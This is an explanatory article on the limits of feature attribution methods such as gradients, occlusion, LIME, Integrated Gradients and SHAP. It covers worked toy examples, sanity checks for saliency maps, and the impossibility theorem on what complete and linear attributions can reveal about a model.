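# The limits of feature attribution: what importance scores say about a model, about causes, and about repair

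## What a feature attribution computes, and three questions put to it

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each method assigns a number to every feature of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the entries in a patient's record. People read the number as the feature's importance to the prediction. For images, software usually overlays the numbers on the picture to produce a saliency map, also called a heat map. The methods in this section date from 2013 to 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, attributed the need for them to a tension between accuracy and interpretability, because the most accurate models for large datasets were often ones that even experts struggled to interpret. The conclusions a practitioner can draw from the numbers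 depend on how each method computes them and on what the practitioner wants to know.

Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numerical settings, until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The weights are then fixed, and the model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a number f(x), such as the probability of a disease or the score for the class "dog". *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined an image classifier that took photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 features, and returned a probability for each of 1,000 classes. An attribution for one class and one photograph is a list φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) with one number per feature. Such a list can hold only a small part of the function's behaviour, so any method discards most of it, and the five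 methods below discard different parts.

### Five ways to score a feature

The cheapest score is the gradient, the slope of the output as one feature changes and the others stay put:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the size of the gradient to rank the pixels of an image. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its influence, and then treated a deep network as roughly linear near a single image. The gradient measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes very slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

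Occlusion measures the effect of a large change. It removes one feature and records how far the output falls:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the class probability at each position to find out whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Whoever runs the test must choose the square's size. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different heat-map technique, describes occlusion maps with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

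Most attribution methods need a replacement value like bᵢ in that formula. A network expects a complete input, so "removing" a pixel means giving it some other value, and grey is only one candidate. The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, with which a method compares the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justified using a baseline by the way people assign blame, since calling something a cause implicitly compares the outcome with what would have happened without it. They suggested a black image for vision models and an all-zero vector for text. For models that read DNA, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. They advised users to ask "what am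 I interested in measuring differences against?"

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model, in the region around one input, with a simpler model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divided the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They switched random subsets of these parts off, ran the real model f on every altered copy z, and fitted a linear model g to the outputs. The fit minimises

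Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), summed over the copies z, with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between a copy and the original, so π gives close copies more weight than distant ones, and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Ω penalises complexity; in practice, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words or patches in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the attribution. The procedure needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier.

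Integrated Gradients (IG) grew out of a defect in the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. At an input on the flat stretch the slope is zero, even though the output there differs from the output at the baseline. Their remedy was to follow a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and add up the gradient along the way:

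IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The line is at the baseline when α = 0 and at the input when α = 1. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. IG is meant to divide the whole change in output from baseline to input among the features.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) has the same purpose and takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value of 1953 divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Then

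φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without feature i

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of the set S come before feature i when the features arrive in random order. The second is what i adds when it joins S. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee's definition of v(S) allows a conditional and an interventional version, which can give different scores when features are correlated. With d features there are 2^d sets, so for all but small inputs the software uses a sample or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

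Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give exact definitions of two properties that SHAP and IG share. A method has completeness if its scores always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

A method is linear if, in any model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get alone. A model has no interactions when f is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), so the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "linearity" for the related property that when a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.) SHAP is complete and linear in general, and IG is too for functions that are smooth enough. The gradient and occlusion are also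 linear in this sense, but not complete.

Completeness is attractive because it allocates all of the output and counts nothing twice. It does not determine how the total is split, so singling out one method takes further requirements. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet their list of requirements, once the user has decided what a missing feature means. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for IG, and they supply new sets of axioms that do characterise the method.

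### One small model, worked by hand

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). With inputs of 0 or 1, it behaves like an alarm connected to two smoke detectors, either of which can set it off. Suppose both detectors fire, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. The baseline is the input (0, 0), where neither detector fires and the output is 0.

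At (1, 1) the inputs sum to 2, past the point where the function goes flat. A slight change in either input leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0).

Occlusion switches off one detector at a time. The score for x₁ is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for x₂, so occlusion also gives (0, 0).

IG follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both inputs equal α and the output is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each integral is ½. The scores are (½, ½), which sum to 1, as completeness requires.

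SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can be added. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.

Two methods score both detectors at zero and two score them at one half, and none of these scores is wrong. The gradient is zero because the alarm would not react to a slightly weaker signal from one detector. Occlusion gives zero because the alarm would still sound if one detector failed. The other two methods divide the rise from silence to alarm between the detectors, and each detector gets half because the function treats them identically.

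LIME can give any value between these answers, depending on σ. If we fit a linear model with a constant term to all four on/off combinations, measure D as straight-line distance, and drop the complexity penalty, each detector's coefficient is t/(1 + t), where t = exp(−1/σ²) is the weight of a combination with one detector off. When σ is large, the neighbourhood is wide, t is close to 1, and the coefficient is close to ½. As σ shrinks, the combination with both detectors off loses almost all its weight, and the coefficient approaches 0.

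Either detector alone is enough to trigger this alarm. That is the most useful fact about it, but no single score reveals it. The table compares the alarm with two other models, all with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The model x₁x₂, which needs both inputs, is the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026).

| Model | Gradient | Occlusion | IG and SHAP | Output with only one feature on |
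|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | ½ |
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 0 |

A feature with an IG or SHAP score of ½ might be able to produce all of the output on its own, half of it, or none of it. A zero from the gradient or from occlusion is also inconclusive, because a model that ignores both inputs and always returns 1 would produce the same zeros. Several numbers together can give a definite answer. With only two features, if one detector's occlusion score is zero and the baseline output is 0, the other detector must be keeping the alarm on. Running the model on (1, 0) is a more direct test, though the number of combinations to try doubles with every further feature.

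Changing the baseline changes the scores even when the model stays the same. With (1, 0) as the alarm's baseline, the first detector is already firing, so the output is 1 along the whole line to (1, 1) and IG gives (0, 0) instead of (½, ½). For x₁x₂ the same shift changes the scores from (½, ½) to (0, 1), and Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid, each for its own comparison. IG and SHAP can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG assigns all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller input and determines the output along the whole line. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

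### Three questions

Practitioners use these scores for several reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to act on a prediction, choose between competing models, and notice faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Bilodeau and colleagues list applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alarms, cancer diagnosis and prognosis, and the chemistry of binding. Lundberg and Lee open their paper with the hope that interpretation will help people trust a model appropriately, see how to improve it, and understand the process it models, three aims that each require a different kind of fact.

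**What in the input drives the model's output?** This question is only about the function f. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Anyone with access to the model can test the claim about "sneeze" by deleting it from the record, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. Counterfactual model behaviour is what the model would output after such a change to a feature. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, so a faithful explanation can still describe a model that is wrong about medicine.

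**What causes the outcome in the real world?** Suppose the flu model does rely on sneezing, and the attribution reports this correctly. A pill that stops the sneezing would change the patient's next record and so lower the predicted probability of flu, but the patient would still have flu, because sneezing is an effect of the illness. A model can use such effects to predict well.

Confounders, which are common causes of two variables, create a similar gap because they make the variables move together even when neither affects the other. An infection can cause both sneezing and headaches, so a model could predict headaches from sneezes with some success, and a faithful attribution would give sneezing a high score. But suppressing a sneeze would not prevent a headache. Nothing inside f distinguishes a cause from an effect or from another symptom of the same cause, because all three can be equally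 good predictors. Sarpong and Commey therefore hold that most attribution methods measure association, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

**What should one change in the model?** The usual worry is a shortcut, or spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a watermark on an X-ray. If the hospital with the sickest patients watermarks its X-rays, the watermark predicts disease in that hospital's data but is useless elsewhere.

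Sometimes finding a flaw makes the fix obvious. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. An explanation would list the ID among the reasons for a prediction, and an engineer could then delete that column. Their own example from 2016 was harder to fix. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on messages held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

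A repair is a change to the data, training, weights or inputs that removes a fault and keeps the rest of the model's behaviour. An engineer who knows which feature a model relies on still doesn't know which of these to change, or what else the change will affect. The engineer finds out by making the change and measuring the model again, both on the fault and on everything the model used to get right.

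## Heat maps from a network with random weights

A heat map can show what drives a model's output only if a different model would produce a different map. By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways of drawing such maps, and often judged them by eye, checking whether the bright pixels lay on the dog or the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested whether the maps depended on the model. They replaced a network's learned weights with random values and checked whether its maps changed.

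### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

An image classifier of that period was a stack of layers, in which the layers nearest the image respond to small local patterns such as edges and the last layers combine these into a score for each class. In the weight-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back towards the image. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. After each step they recomputed the heat map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

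They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one with the signs kept and one with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges. Identical maps score 1. To check the scale, the researchers compared gradient maps with pure noise, and the average score on each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

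The plain gradient's maps changed when the upper layers' weights were randomized, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which weights the activity of the last convolutional layer by its effect on the class score. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed. This 2014 method sends a gradient back from the class score to the pixels but deletes negative values along the way, and its maps are much cleaner than the plain gradient's. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, also failed.

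Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept these two methods' maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. The main finding still holds, because in their own runs the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same when the last layer was random. The bug may weaken one example from 2018, a pair of near-identical maps of a child's X-ray, because one of the maps came from a network whose layers were all random.

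The label-randomisation test uses networks trained on shuffled labels instead of networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but some attribution methods produced much the same maps for them as for networks trained on the correct labels.

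For IG, part of the reason is its formula, in which the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) gives every black pixel a score of zero when the baseline is black. The map of a white digit on a black background therefore traces the digit whatever the network has learned. The signs of the scores can still change, however. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply showing that IG passes the weight test when the comparison keeps the signs and fails when it discards them.

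Adebayo and colleagues compared the insensitive methods to edge detectors, classical programs that mark sharp changes in brightness without a model or training data. The outputs look alike, and an edge detector's drawing of a bird also has its bright pixels on the bird. Someone who expects the network to rely on the bird will take the drawing as confirmation. The researchers also showed how edges can appear in a map without any learning. In a network with one small filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which neighbouring units are on. The gradient is constant across a uniform area because the same units are on throughout, but the pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out.

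### Why some methods redraw the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what Guided Backpropagation computes in a network with random weights. Take one small patch of the image, y, and a layer of filters w₁, …, w_N. Filter i is on when wᵢ · y > 0, and a weight Vᵢ connects it to the score for the chosen class. Up to a scaling factor, the two methods give the patch these scores:

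gradient = Σ Vᵢ wᵢ, summed over the filters that are on

Guided Backpropagation = Σ max(0, Vᵢ) wᵢ, summed over the same filters

The random weights Vᵢ are negative as often as positive, so the terms of the gradient cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation removes the terms with negative weights. Each remaining filter is on, which means it points at least slightly in the direction of the patch y. The filters' components along y therefore add up, while their components in other directions vary at random and average out. With enough filters, the sum is close to a multiple of y, so doing this for every patch redraws the image. The class affects the map only through the weights Vᵢ, and the positive weights have about the same average for every class, so the maps for "cat" and "lorry" are nearly the same.

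The argument depends on the filters being small, because the number of filters required grows with their size. Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided Backpropagation reproduced the cat from a random network with 256 local filters, while the plain gradient produced noise. When every unit was connected to the whole image, Guided Backpropagation produced noise too. Even on a shrunken picture, 70,000 such units reproduced the cat less well than 64 local filters.

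Training changes the Guided Backpropagation map but does not make it depend on the class. The first layer learns to respond to edges, so flat patches activate no filters and disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more, leaving a partial copy of the image. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a standard trained classifier, by altering a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

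Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in a family of methods that includes common forms of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units in the layer below that contributed to it. A popular version counts only positive contributions, so each step multiplies the list of shares by a matrix with no negative entries.

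To illustrate the effect, suppose a network has two units per layer, and each unit passes 60% of its share to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. One class starts from (1, 0) and another from (0, 1). One layer down, the shares are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Four layers down, they are almost identical, at (0.5008, 0.4992) and (0.4992, 0.5008). Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. Software rescales each map before drawing it, which removes the remaining difference in scale.

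Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 ImageNet photographs by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods with this problem, and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. Among the tested methods that replace the gradient with their own rule, only DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) avoided this problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other as it works back from the output to the input, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, its maps converged too. IG, SHAP, LIME and occlusion do not have this defect, because they either use the true gradient or only run the model on altered inputs.

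The matrix argument does not cover Guided Backpropagation, which deletes values instead of multiplying by non-negative matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory, with weaker assumptions, for both groups of methods.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted that an explanation must depend on the model, but objected to the images used in the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it, so two similar maps could both be right. They describe the task as a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses.

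They therefore built three tasks in which the correct map would differ from a map of everything in the picture. In the first, they erased the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to distinguish whole digits from cut ones. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. In the third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify the one from a fixed group of five classes. On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation produced visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the random network's map covered both objects, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

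This shows that Guided Backpropagation depends on something that training changes, but not that the method can explain why a network chose one class over another. Nie and colleagues' account allows trained early layers to filter out parts of an image, and a network whose task never requires identifying the baboon may well learn to filter it out. Sixt and colleagues found almost no change when they randomised only the last layers, or when they kept the same network and changed the class being explained. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks and did not run either of those tests.

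Binder and colleagues raised a problem with the measurement. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a large change. A method that returned random noise would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their good result in 2018 may come from the noise.

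Randomising from the top also changes the network less than one might expect. The early layers stay trained. If they respond ten times as strongly to one region as to another of equal size, random weights in the later layers have only about a 3% chance of reversing that order, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so a faithful map ought to stay similar too.

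They noticed the problem because another kind of test ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order. When they blurred the regions that each map marked as most important, the prediction changed more for Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for the gradient or IG. This is weaker evidence for Guided Backpropagation than it seems, because ImageNet photographs mostly show one object. A partial copy of such an image will often mark regions whose loss hurts the prediction, even if it would mark the same regions for any class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that scores from this type of test also vary with details such as the colour that replaces a deleted pixel, and that rankings based on them can be untrustworthy.

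Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomisation test in two ways. The first version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. The gradient-based methods then did worse, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet. Noise therefore explains a small part of the difference. The second version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, using the entropy of its scores instead of comparing pairs of maps. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods became as disordered as a random map, and no method was best in all four.

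### What a fail and a pass allow one to conclude

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the 2018 paper, had similarly called the tests useful initial checks and not an ultimate measure of quality.

When the test is used this way, a fail still matters, provided that the randomisation really changed the model's output. A map that looks the same with a trained last layer and a random one cannot show a fault in that layer, so an engineer who uses it for debugging will see a sensible picture either way. A fail applies only to the layers tested. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where a map that reflects only the early layers may be good enough because local detail is itself the evidence. A result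 also does not automatically carry over to another kind of network. The experiments above used convolutional networks and a few small fully connected ones, so the user of a vision transformer, which relates patches of an image by a different mechanism, should run the test on that model.

Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on the model, and even noise computed from the weights would pass. Testing whether people can spot a fault using a map that passes requires experiments with people and deliberately faulty models. A map can also depend on the model and still miss the difference that the user cares about. IG passes the weight test when its signs are kept, yet it gave the smoke alarm and the model x₁x₂ identical scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that this difficulty extends beyond toy models.

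## A proof that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing

In a paper published in PNAS in January 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when an attribution method is both complete and linear, as SHAP and IG are, some conclusions drawn from its scores can be no more reliable than a coin toss. One such conclusion is that a higher income would help a rejected loan applicant because income has a large positive score. Another is that a model doesn't use a watermark found on some X-rays because the watermark's score is near zero.

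Both questions concern counterfactual model behaviour near one input x, meaning what happens to the output when feature i takes values between xᵢ − δ and xᵢ + δ, for a distance δ that the user chooses. The applicant's question is about recourse, a change that people can make to their own data to get a different decision. The applicant needs to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases. The engineer needs to know whether the output varies with the watermark at all.

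### The user as a hypothesis tester

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the model is constant in that feature near x, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The user has a rule h, which turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null. The rule may be deterministic, such as "reject if the absolute value of the score is greater than 0.1", so that h is always 0 or 1, or it may be randomized.

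Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, which here means clearing a watermark that the model ignores. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false, and so catching a watermark that the model uses. A perfect test has 1 for both. A user who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and any other random rate also gives two numbers that sum to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule h,

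Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

In this bound, Spec is the lowest specificity over all models for which the null is true, and Sens is the lowest sensitivity over all models for which it is false. So no rule that uses only the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the model could be any piecewise linear function, one made of straight segments that meet at corners. This is a mild requirement for neural networks, since a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, computes such a function. The second is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If all of it lay inside, the scores would depend only on the model's behaviour there.

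### Why the same score fits opposite behaviour

The proof can use models without interactions, in which each feature has its own function fᵢ. The score of feature i then depends only on fᵢ, by linearity, and completeness fixes its value:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)], with Xᵢ drawn from the baseline

SHAP and IG must give the same scores on these models, though they can differ on others. When the baseline is a single point, the score for feature i is the value of fᵢ at the input minus its value at the baseline. How fᵢ behaves between those points, even right next to the input, does not affect the score.

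The table shows five functions of one feature, all with baseline 0 and input 1.

| Function | Score | Behaviour just below the input |
|---|---|---|
| A: f(x) = x | 1 | rises, slope 1 |
| B: rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 | 1 | falls, slope −2 |
| C: rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays at 1 | 1 | flat |
| D: rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 at x = 1 | 0 | falls, slope −2 |
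| E: falls from 5 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, then follows A | −4 | rises, slope 1 |

Each straight line continues slightly past x = 1, so the behaviour is the same on both sides of the input. If the feature is income and the output is the chance of approval, earning more would help an applicant with a score of 1 under A, hurt them under B and make no difference under C. D has a score of zero although its output is very sensitive to the feature at the input, so a score of zero does not show that a model ignores a watermark. A and E are identical from 0.8 upwards, yet their scores are 1 and −4. E's value of 5 at the baseline was arbitrary, and changing it could give E any score.

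The bound follows from A and B. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises at the input. The user sees a score of 1 in both cases and so rejects the null with the same probability, h(1). The user is therefore right with probability 1 − h(1) for A, where the null is true, and h(1) for B, where it is false. These probabilities sum to 1. Spec and Sens are guarantees over all models, so they cannot exceed the probabilities for A and B, and Spec + Sens is at most 1. Looking at the predictions as well would not help, because A and B have the same output at the input and at the baseline. The other features' scores would not help either, because without interactions they stay the same when fᵢ changes.

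In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a piecewise linear model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. They change the model only at a distance from the input, where part of the baseline lies, until the average output there produces the required score. The smoke alarm and x₁x₂ shared a score because of how their two inputs combine, but this construction has no interactions, so a user can't avoid the problem by using only additive models.

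### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient is the slope at the input, so it distinguishes A from B directly. The theorem also excludes conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. Conditional SHAP is complete, but when features are correlated it can credit one feature with part of another's effect, so it is not linear in the required sense. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, proves a separate impossibility result for correlated features and explains why their rankings are unstable.

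Some recent work gives up completeness, linearity or both. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for finding the parts of a language model that matter to an output, has neither property. It learns scores only by comparing them with one another, so adding the same constant to every score changes their sum without affecting anything the method computes. Completeness would require that sum to equal a particular difference in the model's loss.

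A method can fall outside the theorem and still be inaccurate. Random scores, for example, are neither complete nor linear, and they contain no information about the model. A method without these properties therefore needs evidence that its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input.

### Is it only a worst case?

Function B is an odd way to assess a loan. The theorem would still be true if a rule failed on B but was right about 99% of the models that people actually train. That is a serious objection for anyone who wants to know how often the scores mislead, because a minimum over all piecewise linear functions doesn't measure how often a rule fails.

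Bilodeau and colleagues answered it partly by calculating that, for a simple family of polynomial models, the score's sign is opposite to the model's direction at the input in 25 to 50% of cases. Their derivation omits a term for the baseline's mean, so the range holds only when that mean is zero.

A one-feature calculation shows how such a rate can arise. Let f(x) = ax² + bx, where a and b are independent and equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, and let the input be x = 1. If the baseline is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average baseline output is a. The output at the input is a + b, so the score, which is the difference, is b. But the slope at the input is 2a + b, which has the opposite sign to b in 37.5% of these models. The models are all smooth parabolas. When the score has the wrong sign, the curve has turned between x = 0 and the input, so its slope at the input is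 opposite in sign to its overall change from −1 to 1. The score reflects only the overall change.

How often the score has the wrong sign depends heavily on the baseline. With the single baseline point 0.5, the score becomes 0.75a + 0.5b, and its sign is wrong in only one model in 24. The closer the baseline is to the input, the more the score behaves like a slope, so the theorem requires some of the baseline to be further away.

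Bilodeau and colleagues also answered with experiments on trained networks, which are included in the 2024 publication. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on wine quality, and three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They computed SHAP and IG scores for features and compared them with the network's behaviour near the input. For the recourse task they checked whether the output rose or fell, and for the shortcut task whether it was flat or varied.

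For SHAP and IG, the sensitivity and specificity pairs lay near the line that random guessing produces. The researchers measured these frequencies on trained networks rather than proving a guarantee for the worst possible model, so the results bear directly on the objection. They also plotted accuracy, which can be misleadingly high. If 80% of the features are flat near the input, a user who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time without looking at a score. After accounting for this, SHAP and IG did not beat guessing on accuracy either.

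The gradient and LIME did beat guessing in some of the comparisons. This fits the explanation in the proof, because the gradient measures the slope at the input and LIME gives the most weight to altered copies close to it. It also shows that some of the information needed for the tasks was available, although SHAP and IG did not provide it.

It is less clear how far these results extend. The networks were small, and the results are plotted as curves, so readers have to judge by eye what counts as "near the line". A large network that has learned a smooth, mostly increasing response to income would behave more like A than B, and the sign of the score would usually be right. But the experiments show that high accuracy on a real dataset is not enough to make a network behave that way.

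The correct answers in the experiments also came from the network's behaviour near the input, and a defender of SHAP could reply that the method was never meant to describe that. For function B, a score of 1 correctly describes the rise in output between the baseline and the input, even though it is the wrong guide to the applicant's next step. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses Shapley values in roughly this way to find reasons for a refusal. It compares a refused applicant with applicants who passed and divides the gap in their credit scores among groups of related features. Completeness ensures that the parts add up to the gap. As the paper points out, it does not ensure that the comparison is with the right applicants or show which field within a group to name. A large contribution from credit-card debt, for example, could come from a high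 balance or a low limit.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who reports attributions also state the baseline and the other choices behind them, because the reported quantity is underdetermined without this information. Stating these choices helps a reader see which comparison the score describes. But the applicant could know that the baseline is 0, the input is 1 and the method is IG, and still be unable to tell A from B.

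### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer the applicant's question directly by changing the income, keeping everything else fixed, and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a simple version of this test to detect shortcuts. The user tries n random values of the feature within δ of its present value and concludes that the model uses the feature if any output differs from the original.

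The specificity is 1, because a model that is constant in the feature never produces a different output. The sensitivity depends on how easily a random value could miss the change. Let ε be the size of the change in output that the user cares about, and let L be the fastest rate at which the output can change. Then

Sens = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the change, and five queries have a 92% chance. A model whose output can change abruptly has a large L and needs more queries, because the change may occupy only a small part of the neighbourhood.

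Testing many features at once takes far more evaluations. In the example that Bilodeau and colleagues give, ten features require roughly 20,000. The chance of success along each feature is 0.4, so a random point that moves all ten reveals the change with a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. After 20,000 such points, the probability of having found it is about 88%. This assumes that the output changes most at a place well inside the neighbourhood. If that place were in a corner, the chance along each feature would halve, and the same confidence would take about a thousand times as many evaluations.

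Even so, 20,000 evaluations is not many compared with what SHAP needs. An exact calculation for ten features involves 1,024 sets, and averaging each over 100 baseline examples takes about 100,000 evaluations. Neither approach is practical for an image with 150,000 pixels unless the pixels are grouped. But the engineer doesn't need to search all those pixels, because the watermark is the one specific thing to remove.

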